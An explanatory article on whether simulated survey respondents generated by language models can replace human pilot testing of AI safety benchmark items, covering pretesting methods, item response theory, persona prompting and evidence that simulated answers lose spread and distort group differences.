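# Silicon sampling for pretesting evaluation items: can simulated respondents replace a human pilot of a safety benchmark?

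## What a pilot test does, and what a safety benchmark needs from one

A pilot test is a trial run of a survey or exam on a small group of people, to find out which questions work before the full version goes out. The person who writes a question already knows what it means, which makes it hard for them to notice that it has a second reading or that nearly everyone will give the same answer. A pilot can reveal these problems because its respondents know only what is on the page.

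Researchers use tests of a similar form on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the responses. A safety benchmark measures how readily a model does harm, for example by giving a stranger instructions for a weapon. An item is a single question, prompt or prompt-and-reply pair in a survey, test or benchmark. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) analysed six safety benchmarks, ranging from 100 to 11,435 items. Someone has to decide whether each item is fit for use, and trying out eleven thousand items on people would be expensive.

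Silicon sampling is one proposed way to avoid the expense. The researcher writes a set of persona prompts, each describing a person for a language model to answer as, such as a 52-year-old nurse in Ohio with two children and moderate politics. Each described person is a simulated respondent, and the researcher treats the model's answers as a sample. The practice developed in opinion research, where Argyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 could reproduce some patterns in American election surveys. Its proponents offer it as a cheaper and faster alternative to collecting survey data, according to *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026).

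Survey professionals seem to object least to synthetic responses when they are used for pretesting. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, written for a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) warned of particularly serious risks when researchers use synthetic responses for anything beyond clearly labelled pretesting, pilot work or exploratory diagnostics. One likely reason is that a survey goes on to human respondents after its pilot, and their answers can still reveal problems the pilot missed. A safety benchmark goes to models after its pilot, so an item that people would have found ambiguous may stay in use for years without a person ever answering it. No published study appears to have compared simulated respondents with a human pilot of a safety benchmark, so most of the evidence on whether they can replace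 one comes from surveys, school tests and studies of how people judge harm.

### Cognitive pretests and statistical pilots

Survey methodologists test questions in two different ways. One is the cognitive pretest, which checks, usually by interview, how people understand an item and arrive at an answer. Hibben and de Jong, in *Cognitive Interviewing*, describe the aim as determining whether respondents understand the meaning the researcher intended. In the procedure described in *Appendix A2*, the U.S. Census Bureau's guidance on testing questionnaires, an interviewer sits down with one person, who thinks aloud while answering a draft. The interviewer asks how they chose between the options or what they took a term to mean, and may ask them to put the question in their own words. As few as fifteen interviews can reveal major problems if people keep having trouble with the same question. The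 researchers then rewrite it and interview again.

Cognitive interviews diagnose problems but don't estimate how common they are, since researchers choose the participants for particular qualities, as CDC's *Cognitive Interviewing* explains. *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings* (2019) drew samples of 5 to 50 from a pool of 90 interviews to see how many problems each sample would have caught. The small samples typical of most pretests missed many problems, some of them quite serious, and even samples of 50 missed some.

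In a statistical pilot, people answer the items under conditions close to the final ones, in numbers large enough for statistical analysis. The Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, for instance, tried its translated questionnaires on 75 people in each participating country (Caspar, Peytcheva and colleagues, 2016, *Pretesting*). Researchers then look at how the answers spread over the options, which questions people skip, how long the whole thing takes, and whether answers to questions meant to measure the same attitude are correlated. Test makers also want to know whether items are clear and how difficult they are. In *Create the Assessment*, the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs a national school test, lists both among the purposes of its pilots, along with timing and logistics. The basic statistic NCES calculates is the percentage of pupils who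 answered each item correctly.

Such figures show which items have problems, but not why. If a third of people skip question 7, something is wrong with it, but probably only an interview will show what. Test makers therefore do both, starting with interviews. According to NCES's *Volume I NAEP 2019 Science Items Pretesting*, the agency uses cognitive interviews and small tryouts to remove faulty items before the formal pilot, so that more of the remaining ones pass it.

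Silicon sampling has trouble meeting two rules from this literature. Caspar and colleagues advise researchers to pretest on the same population that will take the survey. The U.S. Census Bureau does not generally accept a review by questionnaire experts as a pretest, however experienced they are, because respondents give no direct input. It allows one only as a last resort, under extreme time pressure. Simulated respondents produce answers in the same form as real ones, but no real respondent has contributed anything new. By the Census Bureau's reasoning, a simulated pilot looks more like an expert review than a pretest, however many personas it contains.

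However, human pilots are a less exacting standard than they may sound. Caspar and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted obvious errors in a short questionnaire and asked people to criticise the questions as they answered. Only a third noticed a missing answer option, and almost nobody remarked on loaded words or on questions that asked two things at once. Survey researchers also don't always follow their own advice to pretest. Presser, Couper and colleagues observed in *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions* that textbooks and experienced researchers call pretesting indispensable, but published survey reports usually don't mention whether anyone did it.

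### Kinds of safety item, and who the respondent is

The respondent is obvious in a survey, but in a safety benchmark who the respondent is depends on the item. The table sets out four common kinds of item, with invented examples.

| Kind of item | Example | Who answers it | Who decides the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request the model should refuse | "Write a message that will scare my ex into dropping the court case" | The model under test | The benchmark's authors, often guided by law or company policy |
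| A harmless request the model should answer | "How do I kill a frozen process on my laptop?" | The model under test | The authors, relying on what a sensible person would think |
| A knowledge question | A multiple-choice question on how a virus spreads | The model under test, and sometimes people for comparison | Subject experts, who write the answer key |
| A reply to rate for harm | A question about painkiller doses, with a chatbot's answer | People who judge harm, and later a model acting as judge | The people who judge harm |

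Harmless requests are included because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. They often use an alarming word in an innocent sense, and they are useful only if people agree that the sense is innocent. For both kinds of request, a person or, more and more often, a second language model must also decide whether the model's reply amounts to a refusal.

A correct answer to a knowledge question can count for or against a model. SafetyBench, a large multiple-choice test covering seven categories of safety, counts a correct answer in the model's favour. Spagliardi and colleagues count a correct answer as unsafe in the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark that tests knowledge relevant to bioweapons. In both cases, whether the answer key is right is a matter of fact that a specialist can settle.

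A harm rating is a person's judgment of how harmful a request or reply is, and there is no answer key to check it against. The ratings people give are the standard, so a benchmark maker who wants to know the right answer has to ask people or predict what they would say.

So "the respondent" may be a model, a person taking the test, or a person judging harm, and a pilot of a safety benchmark has four jobs. The first is finding faulty wording, including ambiguous prompts, missing options and wrong answer keys. This needs readers, and people are the natural choice when an item's meaning depends on how humans understand it. The second is choosing among drafts, which requires ranking them by interest, clarity or the spread of opinion they produce. The third is estimating how hard each item is, which requires answers from whoever will finally take the test. That means pupils for a school examination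 and models for a refusal item, and nobody needs to simulate the models because they can answer directly. The fourth is learning how people judge harm and how far they differ, where the population of interest is human whatever the benchmark tests.

So a good result on one job is weak evidence of a good result on another. A language model might be excellent at proofreading draft items and still be very bad at predicting how a cross-section of the public will react to them.

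### Difficulty and discrimination

"How hard is this item?" has a precise meaning in item response theory (IRT), a statistical model that gives the chance of passing an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. In the common two-parameter version the formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the chance of passing and θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, on a scale whose zero point usually marks the average. The item's difficulty is b, the ability level at which a test-taker has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination is a, which measures how sharply the item separates test-takers just above that level from those just below.

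If an item has a = 1.5 and b = 0, a weak test-taker at θ = −1 has an 18% chance of passing, because −a(θ − b) is 1.5, exp(1.5) is about 4.48, and P is 1/5.48. A stronger test-taker at θ = 1 has an 82% chance, so a pass is decent evidence of ability. If a falls to 0.5, the chances become 38% and 62%, and a pass is much weaker evidence. If a stays at 1.5 and b rises to 3, the weak test-taker passes about 0.2% of the time and the stronger one about 5%. Nearly everybody fails, so the item is almost useless for telling these two apart.

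The formula also shows that a pilot's results depend heavily on who takes it. Half of a group at θ = 0 will pass the original item, compared with 82% of a group at θ = 1. A test maker who looked only at the percentage correct from the second group would conclude that the item is easy. IRT avoids this problem by estimating abilities and item properties together, but this requires many test-takers of varied ability to answer the same items.

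On safety items, passing means responding safely. A refusal item is difficult if even fairly safe models give a harmful response to it, and on the WMDP questions a model passes by getting the biology wrong. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted this version of IRT to their six benchmarks using responses from 29 to 82 models per benchmark and no human test-takers. Ratings from 1 to 5 do not fit the formula directly. Researchers must either define a pass, for instance as a rating close enough to the human average, or use a version of IRT that allows for several grades.

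### How benchmark makers check their items now

How many safety benchmarks go through a human pilot is unknown. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and recorded nine features of each, such as whether it scores responses as pass or fail and whether it grades the severity of harm. Whether anyone tried out the items on people is not one of the nine, and neither is human validation of the items, so the review yields no percentage for either. (Yu and colleagues did pilot their own coding scheme. Two of them coded a set of ten separately and compared results, and the team then revised the rules.)

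Their figures show where the human standard is weak. About 79% of the benchmarks use pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels on principled grounds, citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on their makers' judgment, on labels supplied by a language model, or on no stated reason. Although 94% acknowledge some uncertainty, they typically do so in a disclaimer. Makers who take practical steps to address it mostly try to make the labelling by people or models more reliable, using majority votes and agreement statistics. Checking agreement is useful, but it can't detect an error when raters misread an item in the same way.

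AIR-Bench 2024, which Yu and colleagues examine in detail, is an example. A language model wrote most of the prompts and people reviewed them. Another model scores each response as 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 1 for a refusal. The developers compared its scores with human ones and obtained a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is a strong result for the scoring, but it has little bearing on whether the prompts are clear or whether the public would agree with the developers about what deserves refusal. Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark on teenagers' mental health, and their automated rater matched expert judgment exactly on 77% of 30 sampled items. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%.

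In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One, who works on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what harm is, and described using training sessions, long group discussions and several rounds of annotation to bring the experts closer together. Another wanted a benchmark to cover the range of opinion instead of narrowing it, because stereotypes differ across the world. Two had tailored or piloted their benchmarks with real clients, but the study contains no figures from those trials. With only five interviewees, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts, the study can't show how common any of this is. However, only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publication, and the other four had no plans to. If that is typical, any checking an item gets will usually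 have to happen before release.

Some benchmark makers do a good deal of pretesting. The items in *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutoring systems, went through three rounds. First, six undergraduates checked that each item was scientifically sound and resembled a question a student would really ask. Three doctoral students with teaching experience then judged whether each item illustrated its intended risk. The last round used a wider group of online participants with science degrees. By the Census Bureau's standard, the doctoral students' round is an expert review, while the undergraduates are at least close to the people whose questions the items imitate.

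It is less clear how much such audits catch. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of every kind and found that 31.2% contained items generated by language models, so there is plenty to audit. For *BenchBench* (2026), a study of machine-written benchmarks outside the safety field, two people independently inspected a sample of such items for ambiguity, wrong answer keys and unsolvable tasks. They agreed on 97.3% of the 146 items that both had labelled. But they disagreed on four items and flagged only five between them as fatally flawed, so they both flagged just one. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.32. Two careful readers may therefore each miss faults that the other sees, and a simulated reader that disagrees with one human reader is not necessarily wrong.

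### An example: sixty draft pairs

Suppose a team has drafted 60 items, each with a user's request and a chatbot's reply. People will rate every pair for harm from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), and the team will keep 30 items. The finished benchmark will test automated judges, which are language models that rate other models' replies. A judge will do well if its ratings are close to the human average.

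In one of the pairs, a user asks how many painkiller tablets are dangerous, and the reply gives a number of tablets and a poison centre's phone number. A cognitive pretest might reveal that some people rate the request and others the reply, because the instructions never said which to rate. Collecting more ratings would not reveal this. Once the team has fixed the instructions, it could ask 25 people to rate each of the 60 pairs, for a total of 1,500 ratings. If the ratings of a pair typically have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard error of 0.2. If different people rate two pairs, the averages must then differ by about 0.55 before the team can be reasonably confident which pair people find worse. Many of the 60 will be closer together than that, so even the human pilot will not settle the whole ranking. To learn which pairs are difficult, the team would run several automated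 judges on them and see which pairs they get wrong.

The average can also hide disagreement among raters. A pair scores 3 whether every rater gives it a 3 or half give it a 1 and half give it a 5. Under the benchmark's rule, an automated judge that answers 3 is correct in both cases, even though no rater in the second case gave that score. The team may want to drop such a pair as defective or keep it as a record of real disagreement; the developers Li and colleagues interviewed were similarly divided. Either way, the team has to know about the split, so simulated respondents that replaced the raters would have to reproduce it as well as the average.

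## How simulated respondents are made

To pilot its 60 draft pairs on simulated respondents, the team in the last example would have to decide whose judgments it wants, describe people from that population, turn each description into a prompt, ask for ratings, and then collect and weight them. Researchers do each step in several ways, and the method they choose can change the results considerably.

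### The original experiment

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2022; journal version 2023), using GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They turned the answers of each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, into a first-person backstory with up to ten facts, including race, age, gender, ideology, party and churchgoing. They then added an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for", and recorded how likely GPT-3 was to complete it with each candidate's name. They call this conditioning, meaning that the text a model has already received changes the probability of every word that might come next.

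GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote was 39% for 2012, 43% for 2016 and 47% for 2020, compared with reported Republican vote shares of 40%, 48% and 41% among the survey's participants. Person by person, simulated and reported votes had a correlation of at least 0.90 in all three elections, including 2020, which took place after GPT-3's training data ended. The match was poor only for people who identified with neither party. However, much of the answer was already in the prompt, because the backstories stated each person's party and most Americans vote for their own party's candidate.

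Argyle and colleagues were testing what they call algorithmic fidelity, meaning how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model's output mirror those in human groups. They proposed four criteria:

- Readers can't tell the simulated answers from human ones.
- Readers can infer the persona's traits from the answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
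- The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

The criteria have no numerical thresholds and instead require repeated support across datasets, measures and groups. They do not require simulated respondents to have trouble with badly written questions where people would, although a pilot needs this. GPT-3 is now of historical interest, but many later studies copy the procedure.

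### Choosing the population and drawing people from it

The people whose writing fills the internet are not a balanced sample of any country, so a model trained on that writing has a skewed idea of the average person. Argyle and colleagues dealt with this by taking the mix of people from a representative survey and using the model only to predict what each kind of person would answer:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | person) × P(person)

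The estimated share of the population giving an answer is the sum of P(person) × P(answer | person) over every kind of person. A survey or census supplies P(person), the share of each kind, and the model supplies P(answer | person), the probability that a person of that kind gives the answer. If the model is wrong about what nurses in Ohio think, even an excellent census won't correct the error.

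For the harm ratings, the team would have to decide whether it wants the judgment of all adults in a country, of people who use chatbots, or perhaps of pharmacists for the painkiller items. It then needs to simulate individuals from that population. Copying the traits of real survey participants keeps each person's combination intact but requires existing survey data. *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses only group totals. It draws a race from the population's distribution of race, an age from its distribution of age, and so on for eight traits. Drawing the traits separately loses the connections between them, so the sample will probably contain too many unusual combinations, such as conservative Democrats.

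For the 2020 election, this made little difference. Ten random samples answered by GPT-3.5 gave Biden 57.4% on average, compared with about 59% among the survey's participants and 55.6% in a simulated sample that copied the participants one by one. But when Sun and colleagues tried ten questions on other topics, the simulated answers were statistically indistinguishable from the human ones only on income inequality. About 90% of simulated respondents said that growing racial diversity made the United States a better place to live, compared with 54% of white and 55% of black human participants.

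The researchers also reduced the sample from its original 5,441. The election result stayed the same with 217 simulated respondents, but Trump came out ahead with 108, and they suggest starting with about 200. Adding respondents reduces only random error, so no number of them would have corrected the results on the diversity question.

### Deciding what to include about each person

The simplest description of a respondent is a list of demographic facts. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared this with richer descriptions. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society, and the participants also filled in surveys. In the current version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different parts of this material and had it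 predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. For each prediction, they withheld the person's answer to that question.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
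| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations given only demographic facts were about one percentage point more accurate than giving everybody the most common answer. Richer descriptions also improved the averages and spread of the answers, which a pilot needs to get right even though it doesn't need to predict individuals. The standard deviation of the simulated answers rose from 70% of the human one with demographics alone to 87% with interviews and surveys together, and the typical error in a question's average fell from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations. The richer descriptions did not help simulate choices in economic games played for real money.

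The drawback is that interviews have to come from real people. Anyone willing to talk for two hours could probably rate all 60 pairs in that time, so interviewing makes little sense for a single benchmark. Park and colleagues recommend it where researchers will reuse the simulations for many purposes. Two of their results suggest cheaper routes. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and survey answers did as well as the interviews. A team could therefore start from an existing survey that asked people about related matters, such as trust in technology or experience of illness. (For a simulated school pupil, the description would also have to include a level of ability.)

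### Writing the prompt

A prompt for one simulated respondent and one pair might read:

> You are a 52-year-old nurse in Ohio. You are married, have two children and describe your politics as moderate. You are taking part in a survey about chatbots. A user sent a chatbot this request: [request]. The chatbot gave this reply: [reply]. How harmful is the reply? Answer as this person would, with a single number from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful).

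The question specifies that the reply is what should be rated, which the team's first instructions had left open. The first two sentences of the prompt are the persona. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 papers and identified nine common persona formats, which combine three ways of assigning the role with three ways of signalling who the person is. To assign the role, the prompt above addresses the model directly. Other researchers ask the model to think of such a person, or present the same facts as questions and answers from an interview. To signal who the person is, they may write "a Hispanic woman", "a person of race Hispanic, and gender female", or only "Ms. Garcia", leaving the model to infer the rest.

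Lutz and colleagues tried all nine on five openly available models. Names and the interview format produced fewer stereotyped self-descriptions. On the best-performing model, the interview format also brought survey answers somewhat closer to human answers, though most differences between formats on this measure were modest.

### Asking the items and recording the answers

The 60 pairs can go to the model one at a time or all together in one long prompt. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) calls the first method slow sampling and the second fast sampling, referring to how many items go into each call, not how long the model reasons. Of 75 preprints reviewed in the paper, 66 used slow sampling, often because earlier studies had, or to stop one question from influencing the next.

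They tested both methods on GPT-5.4 by simulating each of the 2,012 participants in the Singapore sample of the World Values Survey 30 times, on 27 questions about immigration and ethics. The fast method took 3 seconds per simulated respondent instead of 20 and cost about $302 in total instead of $604. It was no less accurate, as its averages differed from the human averages by 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 for the slow method. Both methods produced far too little disagreement, with standard deviations that averaged less than a quarter of the human ones.

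Similar overall accuracy can hide large shifts on single questions. One question, scored from 0 for disagreement to 2 for agreement, asked whether immigration gives asylum to political refugees. The simulated average was 1.76 with slow sampling and 1.30 with fast sampling, while real Singaporeans averaged 0.52. If a team put all 60 pairs in one prompt, it would also be wise to shuffle them for each persona, because an extreme pair near the top could affect every later rating.

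The simplest way to record a rating is to take the number the model writes. The alternative, which Argyle and colleagues used for votes, is to read the probability the model assigns to each option before it picks one. A single call then gives a distribution of ratings, for example 10% for a rating of 3, 60% for 4 and 30% for 5.

These probabilities are often far too extreme. In Lutz and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9% on one answer in 88% of cases. It was good at identifying the majority opinion, but its probabilities gave almost no indication of how many people disagreed. Asking such a model the same question 30 times doesn't help, since it will nearly always give the same answer.

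Nicole Meister also found that answer probabilities resembled human distributions poorly (described in Stanford, 2025). Asking a model to simulate 30 people's answers, or to state the likely distribution, produced more human-like variation. The team could ask how many of 100 Ohio nurses would choose each rating, which could let the model predict a split between 1s and 5s. But without separate respondents, the team couldn't check whether the people who are harsh on one pair are also harsh on another.

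The last step is weighting. If the team drew its personas in the population's proportions, a plain average is enough. Suppose instead it simulated 100 parents and 100 other adults, in a country where parents make up 30% of adults. If the simulated parents give the painkiller pair an average of 3.0 and the others 2.0, the plain average is 2.5, but the weighted average is 0.3 × 3.0 + 0.7 × 2.0 = 2.3. Weighting corrects P(person) in the formula above, but not errors in P(answer | person).

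### Choosing a model and deciding whether to train it

A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model, the kind behind a chatbot, is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests and avoid harmful output. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, preferred base models because earlier work had found them better at matching the spread of opinion. When they tried the chat version of Llama-2-7B, it tended to put most of its probability on one option, such as "A". Sun and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5's safety training pushed it towards inoffensive answers whatever the persona. That would be a serious problem for harm ratings, because developers have trained chat models on the same judgment the simulated respondents are supposed to supply. However, instruction-tuned models follow a prompt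 like the one above more reliably, and the leading commercial models are instruction-tuned.

The researcher can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a particular kind of data. Suh and colleagues used 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with the distribution of answers in each of 22 groups, such as Southerners or college graduates. Training reduced this quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

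Σ p_people(a) × log(p_people(a) / p_model(a))

The sum runs over the possible answers a. The penalty is heavy when a model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. If half the group chose an answer, that answer adds about 1.96 to the total (using natural logarithms) when the model gave it 1%, but only 0.11 when the model gave it 40%. This discourages the model from putting all its probability on one answer.

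They measured success by the Wasserstein distance, which grows with the share of answers on the wrong option and with how far along the scale they would have to move. On about 500 Pew questions outside the training set, Llama-3-70B scored 0.138 with the best prompt and 0.094 after fine-tuning. Spreading the answers evenly over the options scored 0.178, and a fresh sample of people scored 0.031, so fine-tuning closed roughly two fifths of the gap between the best prompt and a human sample. Fine-tuning also made personas work better. Before training, changing the stated level of education did not shift Llama-2-7B's answers in the pattern seen among people, but afterwards it did, even for education levels missing from the training data.

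Newer models have weakened the case for fine-tuning. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a small model trained on survey data with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which received only a few examples in the prompt. All three were about equally accurate on opinion surveys from the families used in training. On new questions, which include any draft benchmark item, 4.7% of the small model's answers would have to change to match people's, compared with 3.7% and 3.3% for the Claude models.

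Park and colleagues got their best result, 75.2%, by fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on interviews and surveys. But they trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions it was predicting, and a draft item has no answers to train on yet. The small model still has a clear advantage for sensitive material because it runs on a laptop, so the draft items don't have to go to an outside company.

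### How much the setup changes the results

Suh and colleagues tested three ways of giving a model the same fact about a person, for example that they live in the South. With Llama-3-70B, a question-and-answer format scored 0.138 (lower is better) and a first-person statement scored 0.143. An instruction to answer as if living in the South scored 0.209, which is worse than spreading the answers evenly across the options. The format made little difference with Mistral-7B, which scored between 0.153 and 0.162. So a format that does no harm with one model may give much worse results with another.

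The wording of a prompt can even change the language of the response. When Lutz and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B, in English, to think of a person such as a Hispanic woman and write that person's self-description, about 70% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not in English. With the interview format, all of them were in English. Changing the model can matter as much as changing the prompt. Park and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o, given only demographics, showed little of the loss of spread that they measured in Claude Opus 5.5.

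Four kinds of description, nine persona formats, two ways of grouping the items and three ways of recording answers make 216 combinations, not counting the choice of model. A researcher who tried a few dozen and reported only the best could make silicon sampling look much more accurate than it would be on new items, without fabricating any data. Cummins (2025) warns of this danger in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*.

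The usual protection is to choose the setup on one set of items, fix it in writing and then test it on others. Park and colleagues preregistered their main analyses but added the survey-based and fine-tuned simulations and the measures of distortion later. A benchmark team with no human ratings can't test its setup this way. It could run several setups and see whether they select the same 30 pairs. If they don't, the selection depends partly on arbitrary choices in the prompt. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because setups can share mistakes. In Lam and colleagues' study, fast and slow sampling erred in the same direction on 24 of the 27 questions.

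## Where simulated answers match people's and where they fail

To find a mistake that two simulation setups share, researchers have to compare the simulated answers with real people's answers to the same questions. How good the match looks depends heavily on what they compare. The average answer to a question is the easiest to reproduce. How much people disagree, how groups differ, which answers tend to go together and which whole sets of answers people give are harder to reproduce. Predicting what one particular person will answer is the hardest.

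A pilot doesn't need simulated answers to match people's in all of these ways. To rank the 60 draft pairs by harm, the team from the earlier example needs only accurate averages. Finding the pairs that split people also requires an accurate spread of answers, and learning whether parents are harsher than other adults requires accurate differences between groups.

### Average answers

A common measure is the mean absolute error, which is the gap between the simulated and human percentages for each answer, averaged over the answers. If 50% of people approve of something, 40% disapprove and 10% don't know, and the simulated figures are 56%, 40% and 4%, the error is (6 + 0 + 6) / 3 = 4 percentage points.

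Much of the recent evidence comes from Verasight, a polling firm that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated ones. It does, however, publish its prompts and its errors on each question. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe four of its experiments in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* In the latest, they tried to build the strongest system they could. They drew 1,000 adults from census records and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to estimate each adult's party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to choose each answer to 16 political questions.

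The simulated answers closely matched people's on two questions, with errors of 1.8 points for voting intention in the 2026 congressional elections and 2.1 points for approval of President Trump. A repeat poll of 1,000 real people would show similar errors. Across all 16 questions the error averaged 6.6 points. It was 11.0 points on a choice between tax cuts and social spending, and 12.8 on how much people had heard about the American strikes on Venezuela in January 2026, which took place after the model's training data ended. Morris and colleagues point out that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and voting intention. Those three facts are therefore nearly enough to predict either answer, but they help much less with a question most people have never considered.

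Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 lowered the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Asking the model to reason step by step about each person helped more, lowering the error from about 8.0 to 6.7. Adding current news to the prompts increased the error on most questions, because the simulated people's answers all moved towards the national picture in the briefing.

Errors were larger outside politics. In an earlier Verasight experiment, GPT-5.2 simulated 2,000 people answering 52 questions, mostly on subjects such as health care, education and technology. The average error was 14.5 points. Verasight changed its method between the two experiments, so the subject matter may not explain the whole difference.

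A draft benchmark item is probably more like these questions than like one about presidential approval. Nobody has polled it before, and how someone votes is unlikely to help much in predicting how harmful they would find a reply about painkillers. Verasight's experiments did not include harm ratings, though, so this is only an analogy.

### Spread

Suppose 20% of people choose each point on the five-point harm scale when rating a pair, while 10% of simulated respondents choose 2, 80% choose 3 and 10% choose 4. Both groups average 3, but the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2.0 for the people and 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 for the simulated respondents.

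Variance compression is the tendency of simulated answers to differ from one another less than people's answers do. It would mislead a team that used a simulated pilot to decide how many human raters to recruit. To estimate an average to within ±0.1 with 95% confidence, the team needs about this many raters:

n = 1.96² × variance / 0.1²

The team would need about 768 raters based on the human variance and 77 based on the simulated variance. If it relied on the simulation and recruited 77 people, the actual margin of error would be about ±0.32.

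An early test of ChatGPT had the same problem. In 2023, political scientists had GPT-3.5 answer as 7,530 participants in the American election surveys of 2016 and 2020, rating their feelings towards groups such as Muslims and conservatives from 0 to 100. Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human one, which is a loose standard, but the ratings varied too little. They also exaggerated the hostility between the parties. As a result, the simulated data implied that 33 people would be enough to detect a change in that hostility, nearly ten times fewer than the human data did. Shor, Kennedy and Austin observe in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026) that later research has generally cited this test as a success, because the averages were close.

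Newer models still have the problem. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* compares the human and simulated answers to its non-political questions. One question asked how often people had found it easy to get the health care they needed in the last six months.

| Answer | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 43% | 0% |
| Usually | 35% | 40% |
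| Sometimes | 15% | 60% |
| Never | 7% | 0% |

Every simulated respondent considered an undergraduate degree "somewhat important" in today's job market, an answer that only 43% of people gave. A quarter of people said they unplugged from all their devices for at least an hour every day, and 16% said they never did, but no simulated respondent gave either answer. If harm ratings follow the same pattern, simulated respondents could all give a 3 to a pair that half of people rate 1 and half rate 5.

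Simulated respondents can also leave out "don't know" answers, which are one sign that people can't make sense of a question. In its first experiment, Verasight had GPT-4o-mini simulate 1,500 people. When asked about relaxing local zoning rules to build more homes, the simulated people gave almost no "don't know" answers, and the wrong option came out ahead. In the latest experiment, the firm's prompt specified how common "don't know" should be on each type of question, which a team can do only if it already has a fair idea of how often people give that answer.

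Some loss of spread comes from prediction itself, whatever method does the predicting. The variance of a set of answers is the sum of two parts:

Var(answers) = variance between the averages of different kinds of people + average variance within each kind

A method that predicts the average answer for each kind of person keeps the differences between kinds but loses the differences among people of the same kind. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this loss in a Taiwanese election survey when it used a random forest, a standard statistical method that involves no language model. The standard deviation of the forest's predictions was on average 0.72 of the human one. Two language models did better, at 0.84 and 0.85, and a third did worse, at 0.67. The language models' figures may be better than a benchmark team could expect, because the prompts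 included the distribution of answers in the population, which nobody has for a draft item.

### Differences between groups

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy, but the simulated figures are 65% and 35%. If the parties are equally large, real and simulated total support are both 50%, even though the simulated figure for each party is off by 15 points.

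Verasight's strongest system had an average error of 6.6 points for the whole population, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Its simulated partisans were too close to an even split. The ChatGPT test had the opposite error, with simulated partisans more hostile to the other side than real ones. A team therefore couldn't correct the results with a simple rule, such as halving every gap between groups.

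Social scientists often measure group differences with regression, which estimates how much an answer changes with one characteristic of the respondent when the others stay the same. In the ChatGPT test, 48% of the estimates from simulated answers differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the wrong sign. In those cases, a researcher would have linked a characteristic to warmer feelings towards a group when people with that characteristic felt colder, or the reverse.

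On Verasight's question about how often health care is easy to get, the simulation correctly showed easier access for richer people but exaggerated the difference. All simulated respondents with incomes under $50,000 answered "sometimes", while 96% of those with incomes above $150,000 answered "usually". Among real people, the share answering "always" or "usually" rose only from 73% in the lower group to 84% in the higher.

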